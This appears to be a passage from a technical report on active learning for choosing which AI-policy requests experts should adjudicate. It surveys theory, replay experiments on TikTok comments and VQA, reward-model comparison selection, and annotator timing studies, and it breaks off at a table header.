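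Contested policy questions resemble this pool. Experts agree on most requests and split on a few, and those few may be the ones a selection rule finds. Suppose 58 percent of qualified people would want the assistant to ask for a table away from the bar for the guest who has stopped drinking, and 42 percent would not. One expert's verdict is very weak evidence of which view is more common. Finding out would take almost half of the team's 200 adjudications for one type of request.

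Careless mistakes take far fewer verdicts to correct. If each expert gives the wrong verdict on a random 10 percent of requests, the team can ask five experts about each request and follow the majority, which will be right 99 percent of the time. Binary search for the cutoff then takes 35 verdicts and succeeds about 94 percent of the time, even though v is again 10 percent. The lower bound describes the worst pools with a given error rate, and split opinions produce a pool closer to that worst case than occasional slips do.

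For two decades, theorists did not know whether active learning could always beat labeling randomly chosen cases when there is noise. In the bounds described in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), the guarantees for active learning were sometimes no better than those for random selection, but nobody had proved that improvement was impossible. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, closed this gap with a new algorithm. The leading term in its label count is always smaller than the one for random selection, by a factor proportional to v. Hanneke noted that earlier general results had an additional factor that could cancel the benefit. His guarantee applies to the new algorithm, so teams using ordinary uncertainty sampling can't rely on it.

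Uncertainty sampling has a similar limit. Mussmann and Liang (2018) studied it with logistic regression, a standard classifier that outputs probabilities. They proved that, for one variant, the saving in labels is eventually within a constant factor of 1 divided by the final error rate. On 21 datasets, they found that the saving was smaller where the final error was higher. According to Mussmann and Dasgupta's *Constants Matter*, even in a simple and favorable setting, the excess error of both active and random sampling falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so choosing cases well reduces that error only by a constant factor.

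### How boundary queries settle on the wrong threshold

Noise can also cause uncertainty sampling to stop improving altogether. Dasgupta showed this with four groups of points on a line and a learner that must choose one threshold. For the team, the line is again the age of the health information. Most details that are two to three weeks old concern short illnesses that may have ended, so the experts want the assistant to ask. Older details mostly concern lasting conditions, and the experts would pass these on until they are about six months old.

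| Age of the information | Share of the pool | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Under a week | 45% | Pass on |
| Two to three weeks | 5% | Ask first |
| About six months | 5% | Pass on for the newer half, ask first for the older half |
| Over a year | 45% | Ask first |

1. The team begins with a few random labels. If it draws ten, there is a 35 percent chance that all of them come from the two large groups.
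2. The model places its cutoff halfway between the "pass on" and "ask first" labels, at about six months.
3. Uncertainty sampling requests labels for the cases closest to that cutoff, all of which belong to the six-month group. The new verdicts move the cutoff to the middle of the group.
4. The two-to-three-week group lies far from the cutoff on the "pass on" side. The model is confident about it, so no query ever goes there.

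The final cutoff misclassifies the entire two-to-three-week group, which is 5 percent of the pool. A cutoff just under two weeks would misclassify only the newer half of the six-month group, or 2.5 percent. In Dasgupta's version the supply of cases is unlimited, and the learner keeps the worse cutoff even after infinitely many labels. The team's pool is finite, but its experts would have to label most of the 5,000 requests in the six-month group before the learner queried any others, and they have time for only 200. Dasgupta expected more such hidden groups in data with many dimensions, and he pointed to research on text classification in which the problem had occurred in practice.

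A larger random start makes the failure less likely. Fifty random labels have a 92 percent chance of including at least one request from the two-to-three-week group. But finding those requests isn't always enough. Suppose the team makes 30 boundary queries, 15 of which are labeled "pass on", and then audits 80 random requests, finding four from the two-to-three-week group and two from the newer half of the six-month group. The six-month cutoff contradicts only four labels, while the better cutoff contradicts 17, two from the audit and 15 from the queries. A learner that counts every label equally will keep the worse cutoff.

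### Querying wherever plausible rules differ

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a more cautious approach, which Dasgupta called CAL. Uncertainty sampling relies on a single current rule, whereas CAL keeps the whole version space and requests a label if any two rules in it disagree about a case. Its queries therefore cover what Settles called the region of uncertainty. If all the rules agree, the earlier labels already determine the new one. If the only labels came from the two large groups, the cutoff could lie anywhere between about a week and a year, and CAL would query a three-week-old detail as readily as a six-month-old one.

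However, CAL assumes that some rule fits every label. No single cutoff fits these four groups, so the result depends on the order in which requests arrive. If a request from the two-to-three-week group arrives first, the "ask first" verdict eliminates all later cutoffs and CAL ends with the best cutoff. If a request from the newer half of the six-month group arrives first, the "pass on" verdict eliminates all earlier cutoffs. CAL then never queries the two-to-three-week group and ends with the same 5 percent error as uncertainty sampling. The two-to-three-week group is twice as large as that newer half, so the bad outcome happens one time in three.

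Later methods tolerate noise because they discard rules more slowly. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford introduced A² ("agnostic active"), the first active learning algorithm with an analysis that covers arbitrary noise. Dasgupta described a successor, DHM, that keeps every rule whose error so far is close to the lowest. It queries a case if the remaining rules differ on it. Otherwise, it adds the case to the training data with the label they all give it. That label may be wrong, but the mistake affects every remaining rule's error equally, so their ranking doesn't change. Because every case enters the training data with either a real or an inferred label, the data keep the proportions of the pool.

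Because of this caution, early queries cover almost all cases. How quickly they narrow depends on the disagreement coefficient. If each remaining rule differs from the best one on at most a fraction r of cases, then the share of cases on which any of them differs from it is at most the coefficient times r. For a single cutoff the coefficient is 2, because the remaining cutoffs can lie on either side of the best one. When the coefficient is small and the noise is low, even these methods achieve an exponential saving in labels. But Beygelzimer and colleagues noted that most of them have to list all the candidate rules, which usually takes too much computation.

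The team could imitate the approach by writing several versions of its rule that fit the verdicts so far, then sending experts any request on which the versions give different answers. This protects the team only if at least one version treats the overlooked cases correctly.

In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) studied language-model systems that must either call an expert or guess. They represented each request by an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. Their first method calls the expert when a request falls outside the regions enclosed by earlier requests with known labels. The number of requests needed to learn the shape of these regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. On that scale, the team's 100,000 requests would be enough for only about 11 dimensions, and text embeddings usually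 have hundreds. For smaller numbers of requests, the researchers proposed comparing each request with the center of each label's cluster. Their guarantee for this method assumes that the requests form clusters.

### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

A team can also favor uncertain cases and correct for the imbalance afterwards. Beygelzimer and colleagues gave each case a probability p of going to the experts and counted its label 1/p times if it was selected. A selected case that had a 5 percent chance therefore counts 20 times. On average, the weighted error of any rule equals its true error. They proved that the learner converges on the best rule in the set it is choosing from, as long as p never falls below a fixed minimum above zero.

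This fixes the cutoff example. Each of the 80 audited requests represents 1,250 of the 100,000 in the pool, while each boundary query counts once because it was certain to be selected. The six-month cutoff now has a weighted error of 4 × 1,250 = 5,000 requests. The better cutoff has 2 × 1,250 + 15 = 2,515, so the learner chooses it.

The basic guarantee only limits the number of labels to 2/p² times what random selection needs, where p is the minimum probability. With a minimum of 5 percent, the limit is 800 times as many. Beygelzimer and colleagues obtained better bounds when they set each probability according to how much the remaining plausible rules differ on the case. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) presents a later weighted method whose error bound after n cases is about the same as if experts had labeled all n.

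Weights also help estimate how often an assistant breaks a rule. Suppose a team has 1,000 responses, and its model is uncertain about 100 of them and confident about the other 900. Experts judge a random 50 percent of the uncertain responses and a random 5 percent of the others.

| Model's view | Responses | Judged | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
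| Confident | 900 | 45 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 21 | | 60 |

The raw violation rate is 21 out of 95, or 22 percent, while the weighted estimate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6 percent. The raw figure is far too high because more than half of the judged responses came from the 10 percent that were difficult for the model.

A single violation from the confident group accounts for a third of the weighted estimate. If the experts had drawn no violations from that group, the estimate would be 4 percent, and if they had drawn two, it would be 8 percent. One violation in 45 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1 and 12 percent among the 900 confident responses. The overall rate could therefore be between about 4 and 15 percent, even if the estimate for the uncertain group were exact.

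A team that only wants to know the violation rate can estimate it more precisely by judging fewer uncertain responses. The standard error is about 2.0 percentage points with the 50-45 split, compared with 2.3 points for 95 responses drawn at random. Judging about 26 uncertain responses and 69 confident ones would reduce it to 1.7 points, but the team would see fewer of the difficult cases needed to revise the rule.

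Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, reduced the imprecision further by using the model's predictions for the cases nobody judged. Their estimate is the average, over all cases, of

f + (y − f) × s/p

where f is the model's prediction, y is the expert's verdict, and s is 1 if an expert judged the case and 0 otherwise. If the model had given the lone violation in the confident group a 90 percent chance of being one, it would add 0.9 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 violations, instead of 20. Similar responses that no expert saw would enter through their predictions. With enough cases, the confidence intervals are valid however bad the model is, although a better model makes them narrower. In the most favorable of their experiments, Zrnic and Candès saved over 80 percent of the labels that classical methods needed.

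Uncertainty sampling can make an estimate less accurate when the uncertainty scores are poor. If the team had trusted its model more and judged only 1 percent of the confident responses, nine verdicts would represent 900 responses, and each violation among them would add 10 percentage points to the estimate. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, observed this kind of instability when they estimated a presidential candidate's approval from survey data. With a model trained on few examples, sampling by uncertainty was less accurate than sampling everyone with equal probability. They then mixed the two sets of probabilities in the proportion they calculated would minimize variance, with a safety margin for errors in that calculation. The mixture did better than either method alone.

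Weighting cannot account for cases that had no chance of selection. If the experts had judged only uncertain responses, the estimate would have been 40 violations in 1,000, or 4 percent, and labeling more of the uncertain group would never have revealed the other 20. A team that always selects the 20 highest-scoring cases has this problem. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) recommended picking a case at random with some small probability and otherwise following the scoring rule. They also derived the weights for drawing cases one by one from a fixed pool, because simple 1/p weights give biased estimates when each selection changes what is left.

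Farquhar and colleagues found that corrected weights improved the training of simple models such as linear regression but were sometimes useless or harmful for neural networks. They concluded that the bias toward selected cases can help a neural network generalize when it has few labels. The team could therefore use weights to estimate its violation rate but train a neural classifier on unweighted labels, if it checks the classifier on a random audit sample.

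### The gap between the theorems and written guidance

The label counts in these theorems depend on a fixed set of candidate rules. Written rules don't come from a fixed set, because drafters can always add another exception to make a text fit any set of verdicts. The VC dimension d of all possible texts is therefore infinite, and bounds that contain d can't be used to estimate how many adjudications a good rule needs. The theory applies if the team is choosing among a fixed list of drafts. With eight drafts and perfect verdicts, adjudicating three well-chosen requests could identify the right one. Each draft would have to give one definite label per request, but two models can read the same sentence differently.

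The theorems also assume that experts provide only labels. But an expert who explains that old health details need a question because the illness may be over has given the drafters information about thousands of requests. Some theory supports asking for more than labels. According to *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning*, asking people to compare two cases can sometimes produce exponential savings where label queries can't. Those results concern fixed sets of rules and don't cover explanations in ordinary language.

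The theorems define the best rule as the one that agrees with the most labels, which is a problem for contested requests. In the table-for-six case, that rule would follow the 58 percent, and the other 42 percent would count as errors. A team writing guidance may have good reasons to side with the minority, or to have the assistant ask the user. Inverse-probability weighting can still estimate how often experts would object to either choice, because it needs only the selection probabilities and the verdicts, but those estimates don't determine which choice the team should make.

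## Experiments that replay existing labels

Replay experiments measure how much labeling a selection rule saves on a particular dataset. Choosing uncertain cases often does slightly better than choosing at random, but the advantage varies between datasets and models, and sometimes disappears.

### How a replay works

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, used a typical design.

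1. They set aside 20 percent of each dataset for testing and hid the labels of the rest, which served as the pool.
2. They revealed a random 2.5 percent of the pool's labels and trained a first model on them.
3. The model scored the remaining cases. A program revealed the labels of the highest-scoring ones, and the model trained again on the enlarged set.
4. When the training set reached 10 and then 20 percent of the pool, they compared the model's accuracy with that of the same model trained on an equal number of random labels.

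They ran each experiment ten times with different starting labels and averaged the results.

A team with unlabeled requests would need to label a second, randomly chosen set to find out whether its rule was beating random selection. Lowell and colleagues pointed out that paying for those extra labels would defeat the purpose of active learning.

The design also leaves out much of what happens when experts adjudicate. It assumes every label takes the same effort, so a selection rule that halves the number of labels appears to save effort even if the selected requests take twice as long to judge. The stored labels and definitions are fixed, whereas in practice experts may have new disagreements and a team may rewrite its definitions. A replay also doesn't measure how well active learning helps test annotation guidelines to identify difficult examples, a possible motive for using it listed in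 a questionnaire for practitioners in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025).

### Four selection rules on TikTok comments

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, replayed labels on a task that, like the imaginary team's, requires a judgment about a written definition. They collected 277,902 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and trained classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants, as opposed to criticism of immigration policy. After a language model removed comments unrelated to immigration, 25,974 remained, and six crowdworkers labeled 5,000 of them. The researchers tested the classifiers on the 1,200 comments that several workers had labeled and used the 3,800 labeled by one worker as the pool.

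Each run began with 30 labels and added 50 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 530. The researchers compared four rules with random selection:

- Entropy selects the comments on which the classifier's probabilities are most even.
- BALD uses the mutual information score. Its committee consists of ten predictions from one classifier that randomly switches off parts of its network each time.
- Core-Set ignores the predictions. It repeatedly picks the comment whose embedding is furthest from any comment already selected.
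- BADGE estimates how each comment would change the classifier if the classifier's own best guess were the right label. It picks comments that would cause large changes of different kinds.

The study used classifiers built on four encoders, which are pretrained models that turn text into embeddings. Three were pretrained on German text, and the fourth, xlm-r-base, on text in 100 languages. The study also repeated every experiment with labels from two language models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, instead of crowdworkers.

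The table shows how many percentage points each learning curve was, on average, above or below the curve for random selection. The curves plot macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and gives both labels equal weight. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Labels from | Rule | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Entropy | +1.0 | +2.6 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
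| Crowdworkers | BALD | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.9 | −2.9 |
| Crowdworkers | Core-Set | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −3.4 |
| Crowdworkers | BADGE | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Entropy | +1.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | BALD | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Core-Set | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.0 | −4.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | BADGE | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | Entropy | 0.0 | +2.1 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
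| Qwen3.5 | BALD | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | Core-Set | −1.4 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | BADGE | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

Hakimi and colleagues concluded that no rule reliably beat random selection. That is clearly right for BALD, which lost eight of the twelve comparisons, and for Core-Set, which lost all of them. Entropy won eight, tied two and lost two, but its average advantage was less than one point. With crowdworkers' labels, entropy led random selection by 0.2 to 2.6 points on all four encoders in the last round. A small benefit from entropy therefore seems more likely than none.

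The pool may have limited how much any rule could gain. The first language model had already removed irrelevant comments, and the researchers had chosen the 5,000 so that about 40 percent would be hostile according to earlier GPT-5.2 labels. Each rule had also used about 14 percent of the pool by the end. The imaginary team can label only 0.2 percent of its 100,000 requests, so its choice of rule could help or hurt more.

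Changing the question had a larger effect than changing the selection rule. In a pilot, annotators asked for one overall judgment had an agreement of only 0.175, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then split the judgment into two questions, first whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement was then between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale. The two-question version also improved GPT-5.2's labels. With 3,800 labels, the resulting classifiers scored 1.8 to 5.0 points higher on every encoder.

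GPT-5.2 labeled the entire filtered collection for $28, which was also cheaper than the $44 spent on the 530 selected crowdworker labels. ModernGBERT scored 0.771 when trained on the GPT-5.2 labels and 0.726 when trained on all 3,800 crowdworker labels, but german-bert did better with the crowdworker labels. This comparison applies to training a classifier once the definition is settled. A team that is still working out its rule can't use a model's labels to decide what the rule should require.

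Labels from language models also made the classifiers more confident when they were wrong. Among classifiers trained on all the crowdworker labels, 2 to 14 percent of errors were made with confidence above 90 percent. The share was 11 to 30 percent with the full set of GPT-5.2 labels and 21 to 39 percent with the Qwen3.5 labels. If a team trained a classifier on language model labels and sent only its least confident predictions to experts, the experts would never see many of its mistakes.

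### Outlier chasing

Selection can also fail because the model cannot learn the cases it is most uncertain about. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) studied this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. They tested eight selection strategies with five models on four datasets. With rare exceptions, the strategies matched random selection or did worse.

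To find the cause, the researchers trained a model on a whole pool with the answers included and recorded its confidence in each correct answer after every pass through the data. For 25 to 30 percent of the questions in VQA-2, a dataset of about 400,000, the confidence was low and hardly changed during training, so the model never learned them. The researchers then examined a random sample of 100 such questions from VQA-2 and another dataset, GQA, and all of them fell into a few recognizable groups. The VQA-2 questions required reading words in the image or knowing something it didn't show, such as what a symbol on a blanket means. Some GQA questions needed several steps of reasoning, and others were underspecified, such as a question about what is on a shelf that holds several objects.

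Karamcheti and colleagues called these groups collective outliers, and called a question "impossible" if the model's average confidence in the correct answer was below 25 percent. A large proportion of the questions that the selection rules picked early were impossible, and the rules moved to easier ones only when the impossible ones began to run out. Random selection picked questions from each difficulty level in proportion to their numbers. BALD is designed to ignore noise, but it also favored the impossible questions because the model's predictions on them varied.

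The researchers then removed the questions with the lowest product of confidence and variability. When they removed half of the pool, active learning reached the same accuracy as random selection with a half to a third as many labels. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25 percent and smaller still at 10 percent. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure. But the researchers needed the correct answer to every question to choose which to remove, so a team with an unlabeled pool can't use the same filter.

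A more recent survey, *Active Learning Methods for Efficient Data Utilization and Model Performance Enhancement* (Tseng, Song and colleagues, 2025), also reports that many methods for deep networks do worse than random selection, while plain entropy remains a solid baseline. The survey includes no experiment of its own on this point, but the TikTok results are consistent with what it reports.

#### Filtering

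A team can try to remove useless requests before it scores the pool. Karamcheti and colleagues suggested training a classifier to recognize inputs that a model was never designed to handle, which requires a starting set of such inputs. The TikTok study used a language model for a simpler filter, for about $6. To check the filter, Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read 500 of the excluded comments, and it found none about immigration. Even if GPT-5.2 made no mistakes, up to about 0.6 percent of the 250,000 excluded comments, or roughly 1,500, could still be relevant. A team should therefore draw its random audit sample before filtering.

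Filtering is riskier for people who write rules than for people who train classifiers. The question about the shelf is like a request that experts can't decide because the draft rule never defines "outsiders". The drafters need to see that request, but a filter that removed everything models find hard would delete it along with the garbled ones. It would be safer to let experts skip a request quickly and record whether it was unreadable, outside the rule's scope, or impossible to decide under the current text.

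#### Density weighting

Settles described another remedy, which lowers the score of requests that resemble few others:

density-weighted score = U(x) × [average similarity of x to the requests in the pool]^β

U(x) is any uncertainty or disagreement score, and β sets how much similarity counts. If β is 0, the formula reduces to ordinary uncertainty sampling. Suppose a garbled request has an uncertainty of 1.0 and an average similarity of 0.1, and a common type of privacy request has an uncertainty of 0.7 and an average similarity of 0.4. With β set to 1, they score 0.10 and 0.28, so the privacy request now goes to the experts first.

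The formula treats rare, serious requests the same way as garbled ones. If a request about a third person's medical history also has an uncertainty of 1.0 and a similarity of 0.1, its score also falls to 0.10. A β below about 0.26 would rank it above the common request again, but would also move the garbled request up. A team that uses density weighting therefore needs another way to find rare cases with serious consequences, such as a separate quota for medical or legal requests.

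Density weighting also works poorly against collective outliers. It removes isolated outliers, but the unlearnable questions in VQA-2 formed clusters and made up more than a quarter of the pool, so many of them probably resemble enough other questions to keep a high score.

### Missed clusters

A learner can also fail to select a group of cases because it assigns them the wrong label with high confidence, as in Dasgupta's example with four groups. *Performance Thresholding in Practical Text Classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006) described this problem in text classification, and it became known as the missed-cluster effect. *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (Prabhu, Dognin and Singh, 2019), however, found little harmful bias when deep text classifiers selected cases by entropy.

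Both findings can be true, because a missed cluster may be too small to change an overall score much. If the team's classifier were wrong on all 100 requests about a third person's medical history, its accuracy on the pool of 100,000 would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

The TikTok study contains an example of such a group. Crowdworkers judged 33 percent of 51 comments about border control to be hostile, while GPT-5.2 labeled 82 percent hostile and Qwen3.5 labeled 88 percent hostile. Classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels produced about five times as many false alarms in this group as its size would predict. But the group made up only about 1 percent of the test comments, and leaving it out changed macro-F1 by at most 0.4 points. A committee of these two language models wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because they agreed on the hostile label for at least 70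 percent of the group's comments.

#### Diversity selection

Rules such as Core-Set spread labels over the whole pool to avoid missing clusters. If the team had no verdicts on third-person medical histories, and the embeddings of those histories were far from those of other requests, Core-Set would soon pick one for labeling, whatever the model predicted.

Core-Set always takes the most distant case, so it is likely to pick garbled and irrelevant ones, which may partly explain why it did worse than random selection throughout the TikTok study. It can also be slow. Karamcheti and colleagues estimated that one round on VQA-2 would take about 20 hours on a graphics processor and a complete run up to nine days, so they used a faster approximation. BADGE also uses uncertainty and did better than Core-Set on TikTok comments, but on average it performed almost the same as random selection.

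These comparisons measured average accuracy, so they don't show whether diversity selection finds small groups that other rules miss. A team concerned about such groups could reserve a few adjudications per round for diversity selection and use the rest on uncertain requests.

### Typical cases at small budgets

With very few labels, selecting the most uncertain cases may be the opposite of what a model needs. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explained this with a pool that has an easy region and a hard region. If p is the share of cases in the easy region, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of labels spent on the two regions, the total error is

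p × E(m₁) + (1 − p) × E(αm₂)

E falls as labels accumulate, and α scales down the effect of each label in the hard region. In one of their examples, 80 percent of cases are easy, α is 0.1 and the error falls exponentially. If each label removes about 5 percent of the easy region's remaining error or about 0.5 percent of the hard region's, and the team labels cases at random, an extra label reduces total error more in the easy region until the team has about 95 labels. After that, an extra label reduces total error more in the hard region.

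The turning point depends on the task, and nobody knows it in advance. The argument also assumes that enough labels would reduce the error in both regions to zero, which is not true for requests on which informed people disagree.

Hacohen and colleagues tested the idea on image datasets, usually with 1 to 10 labels per category in each round. The usual uncertainty and diversity rules did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse. A model trained on so few labels may estimate uncertainty poorly, which could explain the result. To check this, the researchers took uncertainty scores from a second model trained on every label in the dataset. Selecting uncertain images by these much better scores produced even lower accuracy, so choosing difficult images was itself a problem.

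#### Clustering

Their alternative, TypiClust, combines typicality with clustering:

1. A model turns every case into an embedding without using any labels.
2. A clustering algorithm divides the pool into as many clusters as there will be labels after the next round.
3. The method takes the largest clusters that contain no label yet and selects the most typical case from each.

The researchers calculated the typicality of a case as 1 divided by its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbors. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of image, ten labels chosen this way were enough for 93.2 percent accuracy when the model could also learn from unlabeled images. Accuracy was lower when the researchers picked a random image from each cluster instead of a typical one. It was also lower when they picked typical images without clustering, because those images tended to look alike.

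To go from 180 to 200 verdicts, the team would have to divide the 100,000 requests into 200 clusters averaging 500 requests each. The 100 third-person medical histories would probably fall inside a larger cluster or form one too small to be among the 20 selected. The method also favors requests whose answers are obvious to people, and these requests are unlikely to expose a gap in the draft rule.

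A later paper, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), proposed a test of whether a budget is small enough to favor typical cases. It also found that picking the most atypical case each time, the reverse of TypiClust, beat random selection at large budgets.

The 2026 TikTok results suggest that uncertainty sampling can help after a few hundred labels. Entropy was slightly ahead of random selection on most encoders by 530 labels, or 265 for each of the two possible answers. The encoders' earlier training on large amounts of text may have reduced the number of labels needed. The team's 200 verdicts would provide about 67 per label, so it could reasonably start with typical requests from different clusters and then move to uncertain ones. Tseng and colleagues reported that the starting budget and the number of labels added per round can affect results unexpectedly,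 so no exact switching point is likely to suit every team.

### Labels chosen for one model and used by another

Adjudicated cases usually stay in use after the model that selected them is replaced. Lowell and colleagues tested what happens when a different model is trained on them. Their text classifiers were a support vector machine, which separates labels with a simple boundary, and two neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. Each model selected a training set from each of four datasets, and the other two were then trained on it.

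Active learning beat random selection in 60.9 percent of the reported comparisons when the same model selected the labels and trained on them, and in 37.5 percent when a different model trained on them. With a fifth of a movie-review dataset labeled, for example, the LSTM was 67.2 percent accurate when trained on randomly selected labels, 67.0 percent on labels it had selected itself, and 65.1 percent on labels the support vector machine had selected. One of the worst losses was on customer reviews, where a CNN was 65.2 percent accurate when trained on labels selected by a committee of LSTMs and 74.1 percent on randomly selected labels.

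The harm from selecting text with one model and training another on it depends on the task, and it was smaller for finding names of people, places and organizations. On one news and web dataset, a simple tagging model trained with a tenth of the text labeled scored 75.5 when it had selected that text itself, 75.4 when a neural network had selected it, and 73.8 when the text was chosen at random.

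In 75 percent of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size that Lowell and colleagues tested, at least one selection rule beat random selection. But the best rule varied between combinations, and a team has to choose one before it sees the results. Even replacing the models' initial word representations changed the results noticeably.

The models in that study are now old, but the 2026 TikTok experiments also show differences between models. With GPT-5.2 labels, gbert-base scored 1.9 points higher after the last round with entropy selection than with random selection, while xlm-r-base scored 2.6 points lower. Hakimi and colleagues trained each encoder on its own selections, so they didn't measure how well an encoder performs when trained on examples another encoder selected.

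A team that expects to change models can protect itself by using several models to select cases and adding some random cases. Verdicts used to revise a rule may transfer better than training labels, because a gap in the rule's text exists regardless of which model led the experts to it. But the drafters will also lack evidence from cases that a single model never selected.

### Selecting comparisons between two answers

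Developers often train language models using people's judgments of which of two answers is better. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether active learning could reduce the number of comparisons needed.

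One experiment replayed a dataset of nearly 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human verdict on the one its selection rule scored highest, until it had revealed 4,096 verdicts. One rule chose the comparison on which the model's prediction was closest to 50-50. Another chose the comparison on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. A third picked one model from the ensemble at random and followed its preference. None of the rules did significantly better than random selection.

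One possible explanation is noise in the labels. People's preferences were nearly evenly split on some pairs and clear on others, so a model could be uncertain about a pair simply because people were. Gleave and Irving had expected the ensemble's disagreement to isolate reducible uncertainty. To test this, they replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on the full dataset, which gave them the exact probability of each verdict. The ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement predicted its actual error poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36.

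The researchers suspected that the ensemble members were too similar. All had started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in their final layer's random starting values and the comparisons they had trained on. A committee made of copies of one model has much the same weakness. Ensembles had done better in an earlier study of simulated robots and Atari games, where they saved labels on about three quarters of the tasks.

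Later research supports part of this explanation. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that model size and initialization, the state from which training starts, had the most meaningful effect on performance. According to the paper, most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices, so the 2022 result may apply more to small, similar models than to ensembles in general. But *RewardUQ* evaluated the methods on accuracy and calibration, and better calibration doesn't guarantee that the selected comparisons will be more useful for training.

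*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reported a more favorable result: predictions with low uncertainty were far more reliable than others. This helps a team decide which predictions to trust without asking an expert, but not which uncertain comparisons are worth labeling.

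## Studies of the people who judge the selected cases

Experts take longer over some cases than others, make mistakes and disagree, but replay experiments assume that an expert returns one correct label and takes the same time over every case. In most studies that observed people at work, they took longer and disagreed more when judging cases picked by uncertainty sampling or query-by-committee than when judging cases picked at random.

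### Time and agreement on selected cases

In *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, Hachey, Alex and Becker (2005) had two astrophysics students mark telescopes, celestial objects and similar terms in 1,000 randomly chosen sentences from astronomy papers. The researchers then ranked the sentences by how much a committee of two models disagreed about them. The students agreed with each other less on the high-ranking sentences and generally spent more time per word on them, but both relationships were weak. The correlation between time per word and committee disagreement was 0.16 for one measure of disagreement, 0.08 for another and about zero for a third.

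Selection still reduced total labeling time in this case. When the same students labeled sentences the committee had picked, the model reached a target score after about 24,000 words and punctuation marks, compared with 39,000 for random sentences. The selected sentences would have had to take over 60 percent longer per word to offset that difference, and the measured slowdown was smaller.

In *How well does active learning actually work?*, Baldridge and Palmer (2009) timed two linguists as they labeled the parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. One was an expert who had worked extensively on Uspanteko, and the other had never studied it. The table shows how often their labels matched an earlier set of annotations, and how often they matched each other on clauses that both labeled.

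| Selection | Expert's match with earlier labels | Non-expert's match with earlier labels | Match with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| In text order | 73% | 75% | 70% |
| Random | 70% | 74% | 84% |
| Uncertainty | 61% | 60% | 62% |

The 84 percent comes from only 39 shared clauses, so the true gap between random and uncertain clauses could be smaller. The expert's scores also understate her accuracy. She changed her analysis of the language as she worked, and she often used a Spanish-loanword label that the earlier annotations lacked, so each use counted as an error. A team that revises its rule during adjudication will likewise understate its judges' accuracy if it scores them against earlier labels.

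Although it chose harder clauses, uncertainty sampling was better than random selection for the same working time. It reduced the model's average error by 5.8 percent with the expert and 6.6 percent with the non-expert, when neither could see the model's suggested labels.

Newer studies have found similar delays. *dopanim* (2024), which describes a collection of photos of easily confused animals, reports that images selected by uncertainty took almost a second longer to label than random ones. In *Transfer and Active Learning for Dissonance Detection* (2023), annotators looking for tweets that express two conflicting beliefs spent an average of 11.96 seconds on random examples, 12.78 seconds on examples chosen by entropy, and 13.55 seconds on examples chosen as most likely to contain a conflict. Examples chosen by Core-Set took no longer than random ones, averaging 11.89 seconds.

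These delays are small compared with the benefit of finding rare cases. Conflicts appeared in 3.2 percent of the random examples and 6.8 percent of those chosen by entropy. Annotators therefore spent about 374 seconds per conflict found with random selection and 188 seconds with entropy. These figures are rough because the study timed only 125 examples per rule, but they suggest that slower cases can still be worth the extra time for a team looking for rare failures.

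### From labels saved to hours saved

A saving in labels becomes a saving in time only after allowing for how long each label takes:

time ratio = (selected cases × time per selected case) / (random cases × time per random case)

If selection reduces the number of cases by 30 percent but each case takes 20 percent longer to judge, the total judging time is 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 of the original, a saving of 16 percent.

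The time penalty can be much larger than 20 percent. In *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, Chen, Lask and colleagues (2017) asked two nurses to mark medical problems, treatments and tests in clinical notes. Each nurse spent two hours on random sentences and, a week later, two hours on sentences chosen from different clusters because the model was uncertain about them. The final row of the table gives the resulting model's score, which combines missed terms and false alarms.

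| | Nurse 1, random | Nurse 1, selected | Nurse 2, random | Nurse 2, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
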